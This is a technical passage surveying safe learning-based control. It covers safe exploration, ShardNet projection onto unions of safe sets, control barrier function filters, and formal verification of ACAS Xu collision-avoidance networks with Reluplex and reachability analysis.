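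The experiment did not meet all the conditions of the safety theorem. Baumann and colleagues fixed β at 3 instead of using the formula, and they measured the state 50 times a second instead of continuously. Fixing β at 3 is common. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (2019) does the same and explains that this value keeps the system safe in practice and makes exploration more efficient. The 1 − δ guarantee therefore does not strictly apply to the experiment, and the fact that the pendulum never fell is empirical evidence of safety.

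GoSafe also scales poorly to larger robots, because its safe set covers settings and states together. Two gains and four state variables, with 20 values for each, give 20⁶ = 64 million combinations. Baumann and colleagues reduce the search by testing one promising controller from many starting states and by ending the second stage early. GoSafeOpt, a later algorithm for the same kind of global search, is designed to scale better. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (2025) cites GoSafeOpt alongside other recent methods for safe exploration.

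### The safe weights of a neural network

A neural policy has thousands of weights instead of one or two gains. In *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, Cao and Borrelli (2026) consider policies whose safe actions in each state form a convex set. They note that the weights that produce safe actions generally do not form one, because the network's output is a nonlinear function of its weights.

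A network with two weights can have separate sets of safe weights even when its safe actions form a single interval. Suppose the network multiplies its input x by a weight w and then by a weight v, so u = vwx, and suppose the safe actions at x = 1 are those between 1 and 2. The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both give the safe action u = 1, but their average (0, 0) gives the unsafe action u = 0. The safe weights form two components, one with both weights positive and one with both negative, because any continuous path between them passes through w = 0, where u = 0. The components are equivalent, as in LQG control, because changing the sign of both weights leaves the output unchanged.

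Adding a second hidden unit connects the two components, just as extra capacity does for the LQG controllers. The output becomes u = (v₁w₁ + v₂w₂)x. If both (v₁, v₂) and (w₁, w₂) equal (cos φ, sin φ), the output at x = 1 is always cos²φ + sin²φ = 1. Increasing φ from 0 to 180 degrees therefore moves both weight vectors from (1, 0) to (−1, 0) through safe weights only. Cao and Borrelli show that the set of safe weights is generally not convex, but not that it has separate components.

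Moving an unsafe network to the nearest safe weights is difficult even when the safe weights form a single connected set, because the nearest ones are hard to find and may not be unique. Finding the nearest safe action in each state is much easier. Cao and Borrelli therefore alternate between one step that makes the network imitate the recorded actions more closely and several safety steps that move its outputs towards the nearest safe actions. The algorithm recomputes these actions before each safety step, and the number of safety steps grows with the logarithm of the training time.

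The network's actions on the training states provably approach the safe sets if each safety step moves the outputs roughly in the intended direction. This condition can fail because the network uses the same weights for every state, so correcting the action in one state also changes the actions in others.

The main test was a simulated car race. The expert driver was a form of model predictive control that itself left the permitted region in 25.8% of runs. The trained networks drove without a safety filter:

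| Training method | Runs with a violation | Average lap time |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the expert | 15.3% | 5.144 s |
| Imitating the expert with a safety filter | 6.7% | 5.189 s |
| Penalty for unsafe actions, best weight | 5.8% | 5.136 s |
| Alternating steps | 1.0% | 5.139 s |

This improvement came largely from the training data. During training, the network drives the car and the expert supplies the correct action for the states the car reaches, so a network that becomes safer early collects examples from safer driving. When Cao and Borrelli trained new networks by plain imitation on the data from one such run, 3.6% of runs had a violation, compared with 30.6% for data collected by plain imitation. The proof does not explain the improvement, because its condition failed in the race. Only 6 to 7.5% of states needed a correction, and about nine-tenths of the change that the safety steps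 caused fell on states that needed none.

Neither the proof nor the 1% result guarantees safety in new states, and Cao and Borrelli still recommend a filter as a fallback. Their analysis also excludes the case where a vehicle must pass an obstacle on the left or right, because the safe steering angles do not form a convex set. Steering straight ahead has two nearest safe actions, one on each side, so the safety steps can push the actions for neighbouring states in opposite directions and train the network to interpolate between them. Chung and Kousik's ShardNet restricts the network's output to a union of safe sets instead of relying on the weights to keep it safe.

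## ShardNet: a network that can only output actions from a union of safe sets

ShardNet builds on the safety filter, a component that sits between a policy and a machine and replaces an unsafe action with a nearby safe one. According to *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), a filter changes the proposed command only as much as safety requires. This leaves the policy free to carry out its task. But when the safe actions form separate sets, the filter also has to select one of the sets.

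### How a standard filter stops a vehicle

Engineers often define safety for a filter with a control barrier function h, which is positive inside the safe set of states and zero at its edge. The filter allows an action only if

dh/dt ≥ −γh,

where γ is a positive constant. Far from the edge h may fall quickly, but at the edge it must not fall at all.

Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, studied a vehicle that sets its own velocity u and has to reach the origin. A round obstacle of radius r = 1.5 has its centre at c = (0, 3). With h = ½(|x − c|² − r²), the condition becomes

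(x − c) · u ≥ −γh.

For γ = 1, a vehicle directly above the obstacle can approach it at a speed of up to 1.13 from a height of 6 and up to 0.44 from a height of 5. At a height of 4.5, where the obstacle begins, the vehicle cannot move closer.

The allowed velocities in each state form a half-plane, which is convex, so exactly one allowed velocity is nearest to the proposed one. A quadratic program (a standard type of optimisation problem) finds it quickly. The half-plane always includes zero velocity, so the filter can slow the vehicle down and never has to choose between left and right.

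This can leave the vehicle stuck in front of the obstacle. Reis and colleagues analysed a controller that chooses a small velocity that satisfies the barrier condition and, as far as possible, reduces V = 3x₁² + ½x₂². V is 10.13 at the top of the obstacle and 10.23 ten degrees further round, so a vehicle ten degrees from the top slides back to it. So does any vehicle that touches the obstacle within about 66 degrees of the top. In simulation, even a vehicle that started at (4, 4) failed to reach the origin.

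If V were ½(x₁² + x₂²), only a vehicle exactly at the top would stay there, because the obstacle would curve more sharply than the line of constant V that touches it. Smaili and Berkane's policy also has to meet this curvature condition.

Other designs can reduce the problem. For linear controllers and one round obstacle, *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) shows that a filter always creates at least one such stopping point, and the best outcome is a single unstable one. In its example, training removed a stopping point that had attracted vehicles from a region of starting positions. *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021) shows how to choose the quadratic program's parameters to remove unwanted stopping points or confine them to a small region around the target.

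Reis and colleagues rotate V as the vehicle nears the obstacle, which provably removes the stopping points on the obstacle's edge. In their simulation, every vehicle reached the origin. But the rotation always starts from the same value, so if the controller is continuous, the loop argument still applies and the vehicle must fail to reach the origin from some starting points.

These problems also have causes other than obstacles. In *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025) found stable unwanted stopping points even when the safe set of states is convex. They also found that a filter can make a system circle forever or move away without limit. *Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (2026) notes that the original controllers lack these extra stopping points, but that engineers still use such filters widely, for example in cruise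 control and walking robots.

### Choosing one of several sets

A half-plane cannot describe the safe steering angles of a car that is too close to an obstacle to stop. It would either include the unsafe angles in the middle or exclude one of the two safe sides. The filter therefore has to use a union of separate sets.

For a single convex set, a network can include the filter as its last layer. HardNet-Cvx, an earlier method that Chung and Kousik build on, uses a quadratic program to project an ordinary network's output onto the set. The projection is differentiable, so the designer can train the network with the filter in place, and the output satisfies the constraint from the first training step.

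With several sets, a program could compute the projection onto each one and keep the nearest result. This works for two sets, but one of Chung and Kousik's examples has more than 13,000. ShardNet therefore trains a second network, the classifier, to predict the distances. For each state, ShardNet performs the following steps:

1. The base network proposes an action v.
2. The classifier predicts the distance sᵢ from v to each polyhedron Pᵢ.
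3. Each polyhedron gets a score. The score is 1 if the polyhedron is empty in this state, 0 if it contains v, and 1/(1 + exp(−σ(sᵢ − μ))) otherwise, where σ and μ are constants.
4. ShardNet projects v onto the polyhedron with the lowest score.

The classifier learns from random states and proposals, using true distances computed by solving quadratic programs. Checking whether a polyhedron is empty normally requires solving a linear program, but the designer can work out in advance which states make each polyhedron empty.

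Chung and Kousik's safety proof assumes that at least one polyhedron is non-empty in every state. The formula in step 3 always gives a non-empty polyhedron a score below 1, so ShardNet never selects an empty one. The projection then gives a point in a safe set. The proof doesn't depend on what the classifier predicts, so a badly trained classifier can choose a poor set but not an unsafe one.

Rounding creates a small exception. With the values used in one experiment (σ = 2.5 and μ = 2), a computer using 32-bit numbers rounds the score to exactly 1 when the predicted distance exceeds about 9. A very bad classifier could therefore give a non-empty polyhedron the same score as an empty one. Giving empty polyhedra a score of 2 would fix this.

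### Two safe intervals

Suppose again that a vehicle is x metres to the right of the road's centre, moves sideways by u and has to finish at least one metre from the centre. This time it can move at most 1.5 m. At x = 0.3, the safe values of u are −1.5 to −1.3 and 0.7 to 1.5.

If the base network proposes v = −0.4, the distance is 0.9 to the left interval and 1.1 to the right. With the same σ and μ, an accurate classifier gives scores of 0.060 and 0.095, so ShardNet chooses the left interval and outputs −1.3. If the classifier got the order wrong, the output would be 0.7, which is also safe. At x = 0.6, passing on the left would require moving at least 1.6 m, so the left interval is empty and ShardNet always chooses the right interval.

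The nearest safe action is not always the best one. If shorter moves are better, 0.7 is preferable to −1.3, even though −1.3 is closer to the proposed action. *Learning to Generate All Feasible Actions* (Theile, Bernardini and colleagues, 2023) raises this objection to projection in general.

The example also shows how ShardNet avoids interpolation. Suppose the base network always proposes u = 0, which is unsafe whenever x lies between −1 and 1. With an accurate classifier, ShardNet moves the vehicle to the nearer side. Its output jumps from −1 to +1 as x increases through zero, so the whole policy is discontinuous even though the base network is continuous.

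### From safe next states to safe actions

Designers usually know which states are safe, whereas ShardNet needs to know which actions are. Chung and Kousik convert one into the other for piecewise affine systems, in which the state space splits into regions and the next state is a linear function plus a constant in each region:

next state = C · (x, u) + d.

If a polyhedron of safe states consists of all z with Az ≤ b, the next state lies in it exactly when

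AC · (x, u) ≤ b − Ad.

This describes a polyhedron of state-action pairs, called the preimage. The current state x is known when the controller runs, so substituting its value leaves a polyhedron of actions. For the vehicle, the next position is x + u, and the right-hand safe set requires x + u ≥ 1. Substituting x = 0.3 gives u ≥ 0.7.

The calculation produces one polyhedron for each combination of a region and a safe set, though many are empty. It is exact, so ShardNet excludes no safe actions, unlike filters that enclose the possible next states in a larger set.

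The set of safe states must also be control invariant, or the system could enter a state from which no action is safe. Such a set is hard to compute, and Chung and Kousik acknowledge that this restricts the method to simple systems in practice.

### Learning the safe set

When a designer cannot compute a control invariant set, a network can learn one. Chung and Kousik train a network Q(x, u) whose value should be zero or less only if action u is safe in state x. To be correct, it has to meet two conditions wherever Q(x, u) ≤ 0:

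- the state x satisfies the constraints;
- in the next state, some action u′ again gives a value of zero or less.

Their network uses rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. This makes the network piecewise affine, so the pairs (x, u) with Q(x, u) ≤ 0 form a union of polyhedra, which ShardNet can use directly.

A network that has learned Q from experience usually violates the conditions somewhere, so the designer has to find and fix the violations. The procedure first searches for them by following gradients from sampled points. If it finds any, it trains Q to remove them and searches again. Otherwise it checks all states and actions with a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. Here these variables indicate which ReLUs are active.

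The condition on the next state is harder to check because it requires that a suitable action u′ exist for every pair. A second network therefore learns to output u′, and the program searches for a pair for which this action fails. If there is none, the check succeeds. If there is one, either Q is wrong or the second network chose a bad action. An exact search over all u′ for that pair determines which, and the procedure then either repairs Q or trains the second network further.

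An earlier method by Li and colleagues changed Q in both cases, which made the safe set smaller than necessary. On a double integrator (an object with a position and a velocity, whose acceleration is the action), Chung and Kousik obtained a safe set three times as large with 113 repair steps, compared with 444 for the earlier method.

Neither method is guaranteed to finish, because removing one violation can create another. The correct limit for next-state values is also zero, but the final check flags only values of at least ε, a small positive number, so a value between zero and ε would pass.

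### Results on the double integrator

In their first test of ShardNet, Chung and Kousik used a safe set made of two polyhedra. The controller had to reproduce the rule u = −2 · position − velocity as closely as possible without leaving the set:

| Training method | Squared error | Stayed in the safe set |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.000008 | no |
| Imitation, then repair | 0.8 | yes |
| ShardNet | 0.3 | yes |

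The network trained only to imitate the rule reproduced it almost perfectly and still left the safe set, so the rule must be unsafe in some states. No safe controller can imitate the rule with an error near zero, so part of ShardNet's error of 0.3 is unavoidable. The repaired network had a larger error because its training had to balance imitation against safety.

The other test used learned safe sets made up of 5,325 to 13,251 polyhedra. Chung and Kousik ran ShardNet for 10 time steps from each of 3,000 starts. With the two verified versions of Q, no runs violated the constraints. With an unverified version, 20 runs (0.667%) violated them, and in 5 runs (0.167%) ShardNet reached a state where it could find no action that Q rated as safe.

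Chung and Kousik consider the unverified result promising for systems that can tolerate failures in about 1% of runs. However, a failure rate measured over 10 steps is a poor guide to how often a machine will fail over thousands of steps, because an incorrect Q could cause a failure at any additional step.

### What the guarantee assumes

The proof assumes that the model predicts the next state exactly. A projected action lies on the edge of the safe set, so even a small prediction error can make it unsafe. If the vehicle at x = 0.3 moves by 0.7 m and wind pushes it 5 cm to the left, it finishes 5 cm too close to the obstacle. A 5 cm error in its measured position can have the same effect. Chung and Kousik suggest using a slightly smaller set, which leaves a margin for such errors but excludes some safe actions.

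The proof also covers only the states at each time step. If a drone flies at 10 m/s and chooses an action every 0.1 seconds, it travels a metre between decisions. A pole 30 cm wide could stand between two consecutive safe positions, and the model would allow the drone to fly through it. The designer has to exclude such moves with additional constraints or shorter time steps.

ShardNet does not store its choice of set, so it can switch back and forth between sets. With an exact model and state, this switching would be safe, because every action keeps the system in a control invariant set. It could still keep the vehicle from making progress, and with noisy sensors it could cause the chattering described earlier. Storing the choice and adding hysteresis would help, provided that the controller drops the choice when the chosen set becomes empty.

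If all the sets are empty, all the scores are 1, so ShardNet can detect the problem. Chung and Kousik point out that it then needs a backup controller. They have tested ShardNet only on low-dimensional systems, and solving the projection limits how fast it runs.

### Training through a filter

A filter can also make a policy harder to train. Suppose the vehicle at x = 0.3 should make the shortest safe move, and the base network proposes −1.4. Gradient descent moves the proposal towards zero until it passes −1.3. The projection then returns −1.3 even if the proposal changes slightly, so the gradient is zero. Training stops at a move of 1.3 m to the left, although a move of 0.7 m to the right would also be safe.

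To switch intervals, the proposal would have to cross −0.3, the midpoint between them. The gradient does not move it there, because the choice of interval is constant on either side of that point. Training therefore gets stuck in one component, much like a search for controller gains, even though every action along the way is safe. Updates for other states may still move the proposal across the midpoint, since the network uses the same weights for all states. With several action variables, the projection also preserves the part of the gradient that runs along the edge of the set.

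*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes further difficulties in reinforcement learning. If the filter replaces unsafe actions with those of a fixed backup controller, the executed action no longer depends on the policy, which then learns little about how to avoid the next intervention. Treating the filter as part of the environment restores a gradient, but many different proposals then lead to the same result. At x = 0.3, for example, ShardNet turns every proposal between −0.3 and 0.7 into 0.7, so the learner can't tell which of these proposals is better. Sudden interventions also make the estimated gradients vary more.

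Chung and Kousik's experiments do not show how much this matters for ShardNet, because their controllers learned to imitate a known rule.

Cao and colleagues propose to intervene gradually. Their method, AutoSafe, executes

(1 − λ) · learned action + λ · backup action,

where λ rises from 0 to 1 as the risk increases. This preserves the gradient unless λ reaches 1, and it reduces the variance of the policy's random exploration by a factor of (1 − λ)². However, they assume that the possible actions form a convex set. This holds for a range of motor commands, but not for the safe moves around an obstacle. If the learned action is 0.7 and the backup action is −1.3, the vehicle finishes at 1 − 2λ metres, which is inside the obstacle for every λ between 0 and 1. Gradual intervention has turned into mode averaging.

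AutoSafe can also switch abruptly to the backup action when a check finds an action unsafe. This could prevent the collision, but it brings back the sudden interventions. A backup controller that passes on the same side as the learned action would avoid both problems.

### Learning to produce every safe action

Theile and colleagues try to avoid corrections. They train a network, the feasibility policy, that takes the state and an extra input z and should produce a different safe action for each z. Another policy can then learn which z is best for the task. The designer needs only a test for whether an action is safe, not a description of the safe set as polyhedra.

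Training compares the distribution of generated actions with a uniform distribution over all safe actions. This moves generated actions towards safe regions that contain too few of them and away from unsafe regions. Theile and colleagues mainly use the Jensen–Shannon divergence for the comparison, which penalises both missing a safe region and producing unsafe actions.

In one test, the network received a map of obstacles and generated 256 curved paths for a robot. On each of two maps with separate groups of safe paths, 254 of the 256 were safe. Theile and colleagues think the two unsafe paths came from the transitions between groups. The network generated more unsafe paths on a third map, where the safe paths formed four small groups far apart.

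*Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints* (2024), which develops the method further, notes that a perfect feasibility policy would make a constrained learning problem unconstrained. But when the safe actions form separate sets and the range of z is connected, no continuous network can be a perfect feasibility policy, for the same reason that generative robot policies produce some samples between modes.

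The team also compared training methods on a simulated gripper that picks up objects of five shapes, one of which did not appear in training. The H-shaped object has five separate groups of good grasps. The last column shows how often each method used the rarest group for a given object:

| Training method | Successful grasps, all shapes | Rarest group, H shape |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 89.5% | 9.7% |
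| Forward KL divergence | 85.0% | 9.3% |
| Reverse KL divergence | 82.3% | 5.6% |
| Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning | 85.6% | 0.0% |
| Conditional GAN | 66.0% | 1.7% |

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning almost always used a single group but had the second-highest success rate. Rejecting the 10% of actions that another network rated least likely to succeed raised the Jensen–Shannon method's success rate to 91.6% but reduced the rarest group's share to 9.2%.

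These rates are far from ShardNet's guarantee, though the gripper's task is much more complex than controlling a double integrator. Theile and colleagues expect that the abrupt transitions between groups could make it harder to train a deterministic policy to choose z. Smoother transitions would help but would probably produce more unsafe actions.

### Training with bounded violations

In *Failing with Grace*, Vlantis, Bridgeman and Zavlanos (2021) accept that a network may be unsafe in some states and limit how unsafe it can be. They used 500 example routes from a planner to train networks to steer a rectangular robot through two rooms and a corridor.

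The method divides the robot's possible positions and orientations into box-shaped cells. For each cell, it computes a range that contains every action the network could output there, then uses that range to compute a box that contains every possible next state. The training loss penalizes the part of this next-state box that lies outside the safe cells. The method splits a cell into smaller ones only if its next-state box extends too far into unsafe space, which roughly halved the number of cells.

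The table shows how 50 rounds of retraining changed three networks:

| Hidden layers | Smallest cell width | Volume of next states outside the safe cells | Cells with possible violations | Imitation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1 m | −84.6% | −31.6% | 3.42 → 3.67 |
| 3 | 0.25 m | −54.4% | −15.3% | 3.42 → 3.61 |
| 2 | 0.1 m | −30.9% | −9.5% | 3.53 → 3.79 |

The possible violations became much smaller, but most of the affected cells still had them. Some of these violations may not be real, because each box also contains states that the robot cannot reach. The penalty weight also differed between rows, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of cell size or network size.

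The bound applies to one time step. A designer can use it to see where the robot might overlap a wall and by how much, for example a few centimetres. That may be acceptable for a slow robot with a soft bumper, but for a car even a small overlap is a collision, and the bound does not cover what happens after it.

The test did not include an obstacle with a route on either side. If a continuous network used both routes, the penalty could narrow the unsafe band between them but not remove it. If a policy instead jumped from one route to the other, the bounds on its actions in any cell containing the switching line would run from left to right and include the unsafe actions in between, even if the policy never chose them. The designer would have to divide the cells along that line, which also matters when using such bounds to verify a finished policy.

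## Aircraft collision avoidance and formal verification

An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air while its controller decides which way to avoid another aircraft, so large commercial aircraft must carry a system that warns the pilots of a possible collision and tells them how to avoid it. ACAS X is a newer family of such systems. Its version for large crewed aircraft advises pilots to climb or descend, and its version for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, advises remote pilots to turn left or right. Researchers have used small neural networks based on ACAS Xu to test formal verification, which means proving that a property holds for every input in a stated region.

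### Scores instead of turn rates

ACAS Xu chooses among five advisories: a weak turn to the left or right (1.5 degrees per second), a strong turn to the left or right (3 degrees per second), and "clear of conflict", which requires no turn. Its inputs are the distance and direction of the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's relative heading, both speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The designers computed a score for every advisory in a large number of encounters, with the lowest score marking the best advisory, and stored the scores in a table.

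The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for the certified computers on board. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) reports that neural networks trained to reproduce the table's scores performed as well as the table in simulation. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues set out to verify a prototype with 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until vertical separation ends. Together, the 45 networks need less than 3 megabytes.

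Scoring avoids mode averaging, as it does in the driving system of Jiang and colleagues. Suppose an intruder is straight ahead and the table, in which lower scores are better, gives both strong turns a score of 10 and "clear of conflict" (flying straight) a score of 500. A network trained on the table learns a separate score for each option, so the system picks one of the turns. It would pick flying straight only if the network's errors closed the 490-point gap. The scores can also vary smoothly while the choice jumps, as the energy does in Florence and colleagues' work on robot manipulation.

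Smaller errors can still move the boundary between choosing a left turn and a right turn. Suppose that, as the intruder's position shifts sideways, one turn's score rises by 0.1 points per foot and the other's falls by the same amount, so their difference changes by 0.2 points per foot. If each score may be wrong by 5 points, the difference may be wrong by 10, and the boundary can move by 10/0.2 = 50 feet. This matters only where one turn avoids the intruder and the other doesn't.

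Training can make such errors less likely. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) presents two open-source systems modelled on early versions of ACAS X: HorizontalCAS, which advises turns, and VerticalCAS, which advises climbs and descents. Their training loss penalises an error much more heavily if it makes the best advisory look worse or another advisory look better. The networks still chose a different advisory from the table in 2.1% of cases for HorizontalCAS and 5.1% for VerticalCAS.

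### Failures that tests miss

Simulations can show that most of these disagreements are harmless, but they can easily miss a rare dangerous one. If 1 state in 10,000 is unsafe, the probability that 1,000 random tests all miss it is

0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90.

If 1 in 10,000 states is unsafe, a tester needs about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance of finding an unsafe state. In general, the number of tests needed is about 3 divided by the share of unsafe states. Katz and colleagues mention an earlier certification method that used 1.5 million simulated encounters. If none failed, a tester could be 95% confident that fewer than about 2 in a million encounters fail, provided that each kind of encounter is as frequent in reality as in the simulation.

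Even very dense sampling can miss actions that a network could choose. In *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) studied a network that drives a simulated car up a hill. They divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 341,523 cells and asked which actions the network could choose in each. They tested 100 random states per cell, more than 34 million in total, and missed an action in one cell. A verifier called ReluVal found that action and took less than half as long as the sampling.

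### How a verifier works

The networks in these systems use ReLUs, which output max(0, z) for an input z. For any fixed choice of which units are on (z > 0) and which are off, the network is a linear function, and checking it is a standard problem. But the 300 units in each ACAS Xu network have 2³⁰⁰ possible on/off combinations, or about 2 · 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues prove that the general verification problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

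Their verifier, Reluplex, extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. It searches for a counterexample, an input in the stated region for which the network violates the property:

1. It treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables that may temporarily disagree.
2. It repairs violated inequalities and mismatched ReLUs one at a time.
3. If it has had to repair the same ReLU five times, it splits the problem into one case where the unit is on and another where it is off.
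4. It uses what it has learned about the range of each variable to determine the state of other units without splitting.

Reluplex's search ends with either a counterexample or a proof that none exists. After it had split on about 10% of the units, the ranges often determined the rest. It solved each of eight simple test problems within 93 seconds, while the best of five general-purpose solvers solved only three within the four-hour limit.

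Most leading verifiers now combine bound propagation with branch and bound. They start with a box of possible inputs and calculate, layer by layer, a range that contains every value each unit could take. If every output in the final range satisfies the property, the proof is complete. Otherwise, the verifier divides the box, or splits a ReLU into its two cases, and calculates tighter ranges for each part. ReluVal, which propagates bounds and divides boxes, took 73 seconds for the car on the hill, while Reluplex took almost 16 hours.

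### Bounds near a switch

A small example shows why these ranges are loosest where a policy changes sides. Let x be a vehicle's distance to the right of the centre line in metres, and let its policy be

u = −1 + max(0, 100x + 1) − max(0, 100x − 1).

The policy steers fully left (−1) if the vehicle is more than 1 cm left of the line and fully right (+1) if it is more than 1 cm right of it. Between these points, the steering command u rises from −1 to +1.

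For starts between 2 and 4 cm to the right, both ReLUs are on. The terms in x cancel, so a verifier that tracks them computes u as exactly 1. For starts between 2 cm left and 2 cm right, each ReLU could be on or off. The verifier then encloses each one between straight lines, and one common choice of lines gives u a range of −2 to 2, when the true range is −1 to 1. For a policy ten times as steep, the same calculation would give −20 to 20, although the true range would be unchanged.

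Splitting both units makes the bounds exact, because u is linear on each of the three remaining pieces. But if the vehicle must steer at least 0.5 to one side, the verifier now finds a real counterexample at x = 0, in an unsafe band 1 cm wide. Further splitting cannot prove the policy safe, because a continuous policy that steers to both sides must pass through the unsafe steering values between them.

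A policy that jumps between advisories can pass such a check. In a cell that crosses the boundary, the verifier lists left and right turns as possible advisories, but it does not have to list flying straight.

### Stating that either side is safe

The property in the last example, u ≤ −0.5 or u ≥ 0.5, is a disjunction that must hold for each state separately. Checking whether the policy always steers left, and then whether it always steers right, would give a counterexample to each claim, even for a safe policy that steers left in some states and right in others.

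A verifier searches for violations, so the user has to state the negation of the property. Here that is −0.5 < u < 0.5, a single pair of inequalities. Larger unions need more cases. If an action has two components and the safe set is two rectangles, an unsafe action lies beyond at least one side of each rectangle. This gives 4 · 4 = 16 cases, some of which may be empty. Ten rectangles give 4¹⁰ cases, or more than a million.

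When each advisory has a score, the requirement "turn left or right, but do not fly straight" is easy to check. It fails only if "clear of conflict" has the lowest score, that is, if four inequalities all hold. The requirement "clear of conflict or weak left" needs three separate searches, one for each of the other advisories.

The safe actions often also depend on the state. In the earlier obstacle example, a sideways move u is safe if x + u ≥ 1 or x + u ≤ −1. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, explain that the usual format for stating properties allowed disjunctions but had no general support for linear arithmetic constraints, so the designers of one benchmark added connections that copied their network's inputs to its output. A 2026 version of the format can express more properties, including some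 that involve several networks or several uses of the same network.

### What Reluplex found

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks, some of them on many networks:

| Property | Networks | Proved | Counterexample | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit if the intruder is far away and much slower | 45 | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| "Clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory in that situation | 36 | 1 | 35 | 0 |
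| Never "clear of conflict" if the intruder is close ahead and approaching | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| Never "clear of conflict" if a slower intruder is close ahead | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| Six other properties, one network each | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The third and fourth properties rule out heading straight for the obstacle and leave the network free to choose a side. But they cover only small regions. In the third, the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and the aircraft approach each other at more than 1,900 feet per second, so they meet in less than a second. Even a strong turn moves an aircraft only about 20 feet sideways in that time. The proof therefore shows that the network gives consistent advice, but not that the advice comes early enough.

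The 35 counterexamples to the second property turned out to be acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, a form of hysteresis, so "clear of conflict" can score badly even if the intruder is far away. This bias does not always determine the advisory, since one of the proved properties requires a network to advise a strong left turn when an intruder is nearby, even if the previous advisory was a weak right turn.

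The other counterexample was a real error. If the vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was a weak left turn, the network should keep advising that turn or advise "clear of conflict". Reluplex took 11 hours to find an input for which the network did neither and disagreed with the original table. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy, and the team intended to correct it by retraining the network.

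Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness, which requires the advisory to stay the same for every input within a distance δ of a given point. The property held for δ = 0.025 and failed for δ = 0.05 at two of the five points. A policy that switches between advisories always fails this test close enough to a switching boundary, even if both advisories are safe there. It is therefore more useful near such a boundary to verify that the policy gives one of the safe advisories.

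Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic for speed. It monitors the accumulated rounding error, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring does not fully guarantee correct answers.

### Following an encounter to its end

A correct advisory at one moment does not prove that the aircraft will stay apart. Chung and Kousik's learned safe set reduces this problem to a check of single steps, because its value function represents what can happen later. Julian and Kochenderfer instead follow the whole encounter, a method known as closed-loop reachability:

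1. They divide the possible encounters into small cells.
2. A verifier determines which advisories the network could give anywhere in each cell.
3. They start with every cell in which an encounter could begin.
4. For each of these cells and each possible advisory, they calculate a region that contains every state the aircraft could reach one second later.
5. They mark every cell that overlaps this region as reachable, and repeat the calculation from the marked cells.

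The proof succeeds if the set of reachable cells stops changing and never includes a near mid-air collision, defined as a separation of less than 100 feet vertically and less than 500 feet horizontally. The method assumes that any advisory found in a cell could occur anywhere in that cell, so it covers every encounter that can happen, along with some that cannot.

Julian and Kochenderfer proved both of their systems safe under specific assumptions about how the aircraft move:

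| | VerticalCAS | HorizontalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 9 | 40 |
| Cells | 653,600 | 74.1 million |
| Questions for the verifier | 52.5 million | 14.8 billion |
| Computing time for these questions | 5.5 CPU-hours | 227 CPU-hours |
| Guaranteed separation | 390 feet vertically | 1,046 feet horizontally |

If the proof fails, the system may still be safe. For the car on the hill, the method guaranteed that the car would reach the top with disturbances up to 0.25, but in worst-case simulations the car reached it with disturbances up to almost 0.5. Smaller cells reduce this gap but take more computing time.

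*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) lists later studies by Clavière et al., Akintunde et al., and Lopez et al. that applied reachability to collision avoidance networks. It also describes an alternative in which a second neural network represents the system's motion, so that a verifier can examine the controller and the motion together.

### Reversals caused by delay and sensor errors

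The proof for VerticalCAS fails if the pilot may respond up to three seconds late. For example, the system may advise a descent when the aircraft is just below the intruder, while the pilot is still following an earlier advisory to climb and ends up above the intruder. The system then advises a climb, but by this time the pilot has begun to descend. This cycle can repeat until the two aircraft come too close.

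Sanfelice and colleagues described the same chattering for noisy sensors, but here the delay causes it. VerticalCAS already takes its previous advisory into account, and its designers penalised reversals when they computed the scores, but neither measure was enough. Julian and Kochenderfer restored the proof by adding a rule that blocks a second reversal. The rule is a stronger form of hysteresis because it applies regardless of the scores.

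Sensor errors caused a similar problem for HorizontalCAS. Julian and Kochenderfer allowed the intruder's measured position to be wrong by up to 5% of its distance, or 500 feet at 10,000 feet. Verification then took about a hundred times as long because it had to cover larger regions. In many cells, the network could advise either a strong left or a strong right turn, whatever the previous advisory had been, so the analysis could not rule out a series of reversals ending in a near collision. Julian and Kochenderfer suggest penalising reversals more heavily or blocking repeated ones, as in VerticalCAS.

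### Verification tools in 2026

Verifiers can now handle much larger networks than those of ACAS Xu, at least for questions about a single output. In the 2026 neural network verification competition, 13 tools worked on 30 sets of problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets for the previous year. A tool gets 10 points for each correct answer and loses 150 for each wrong one.

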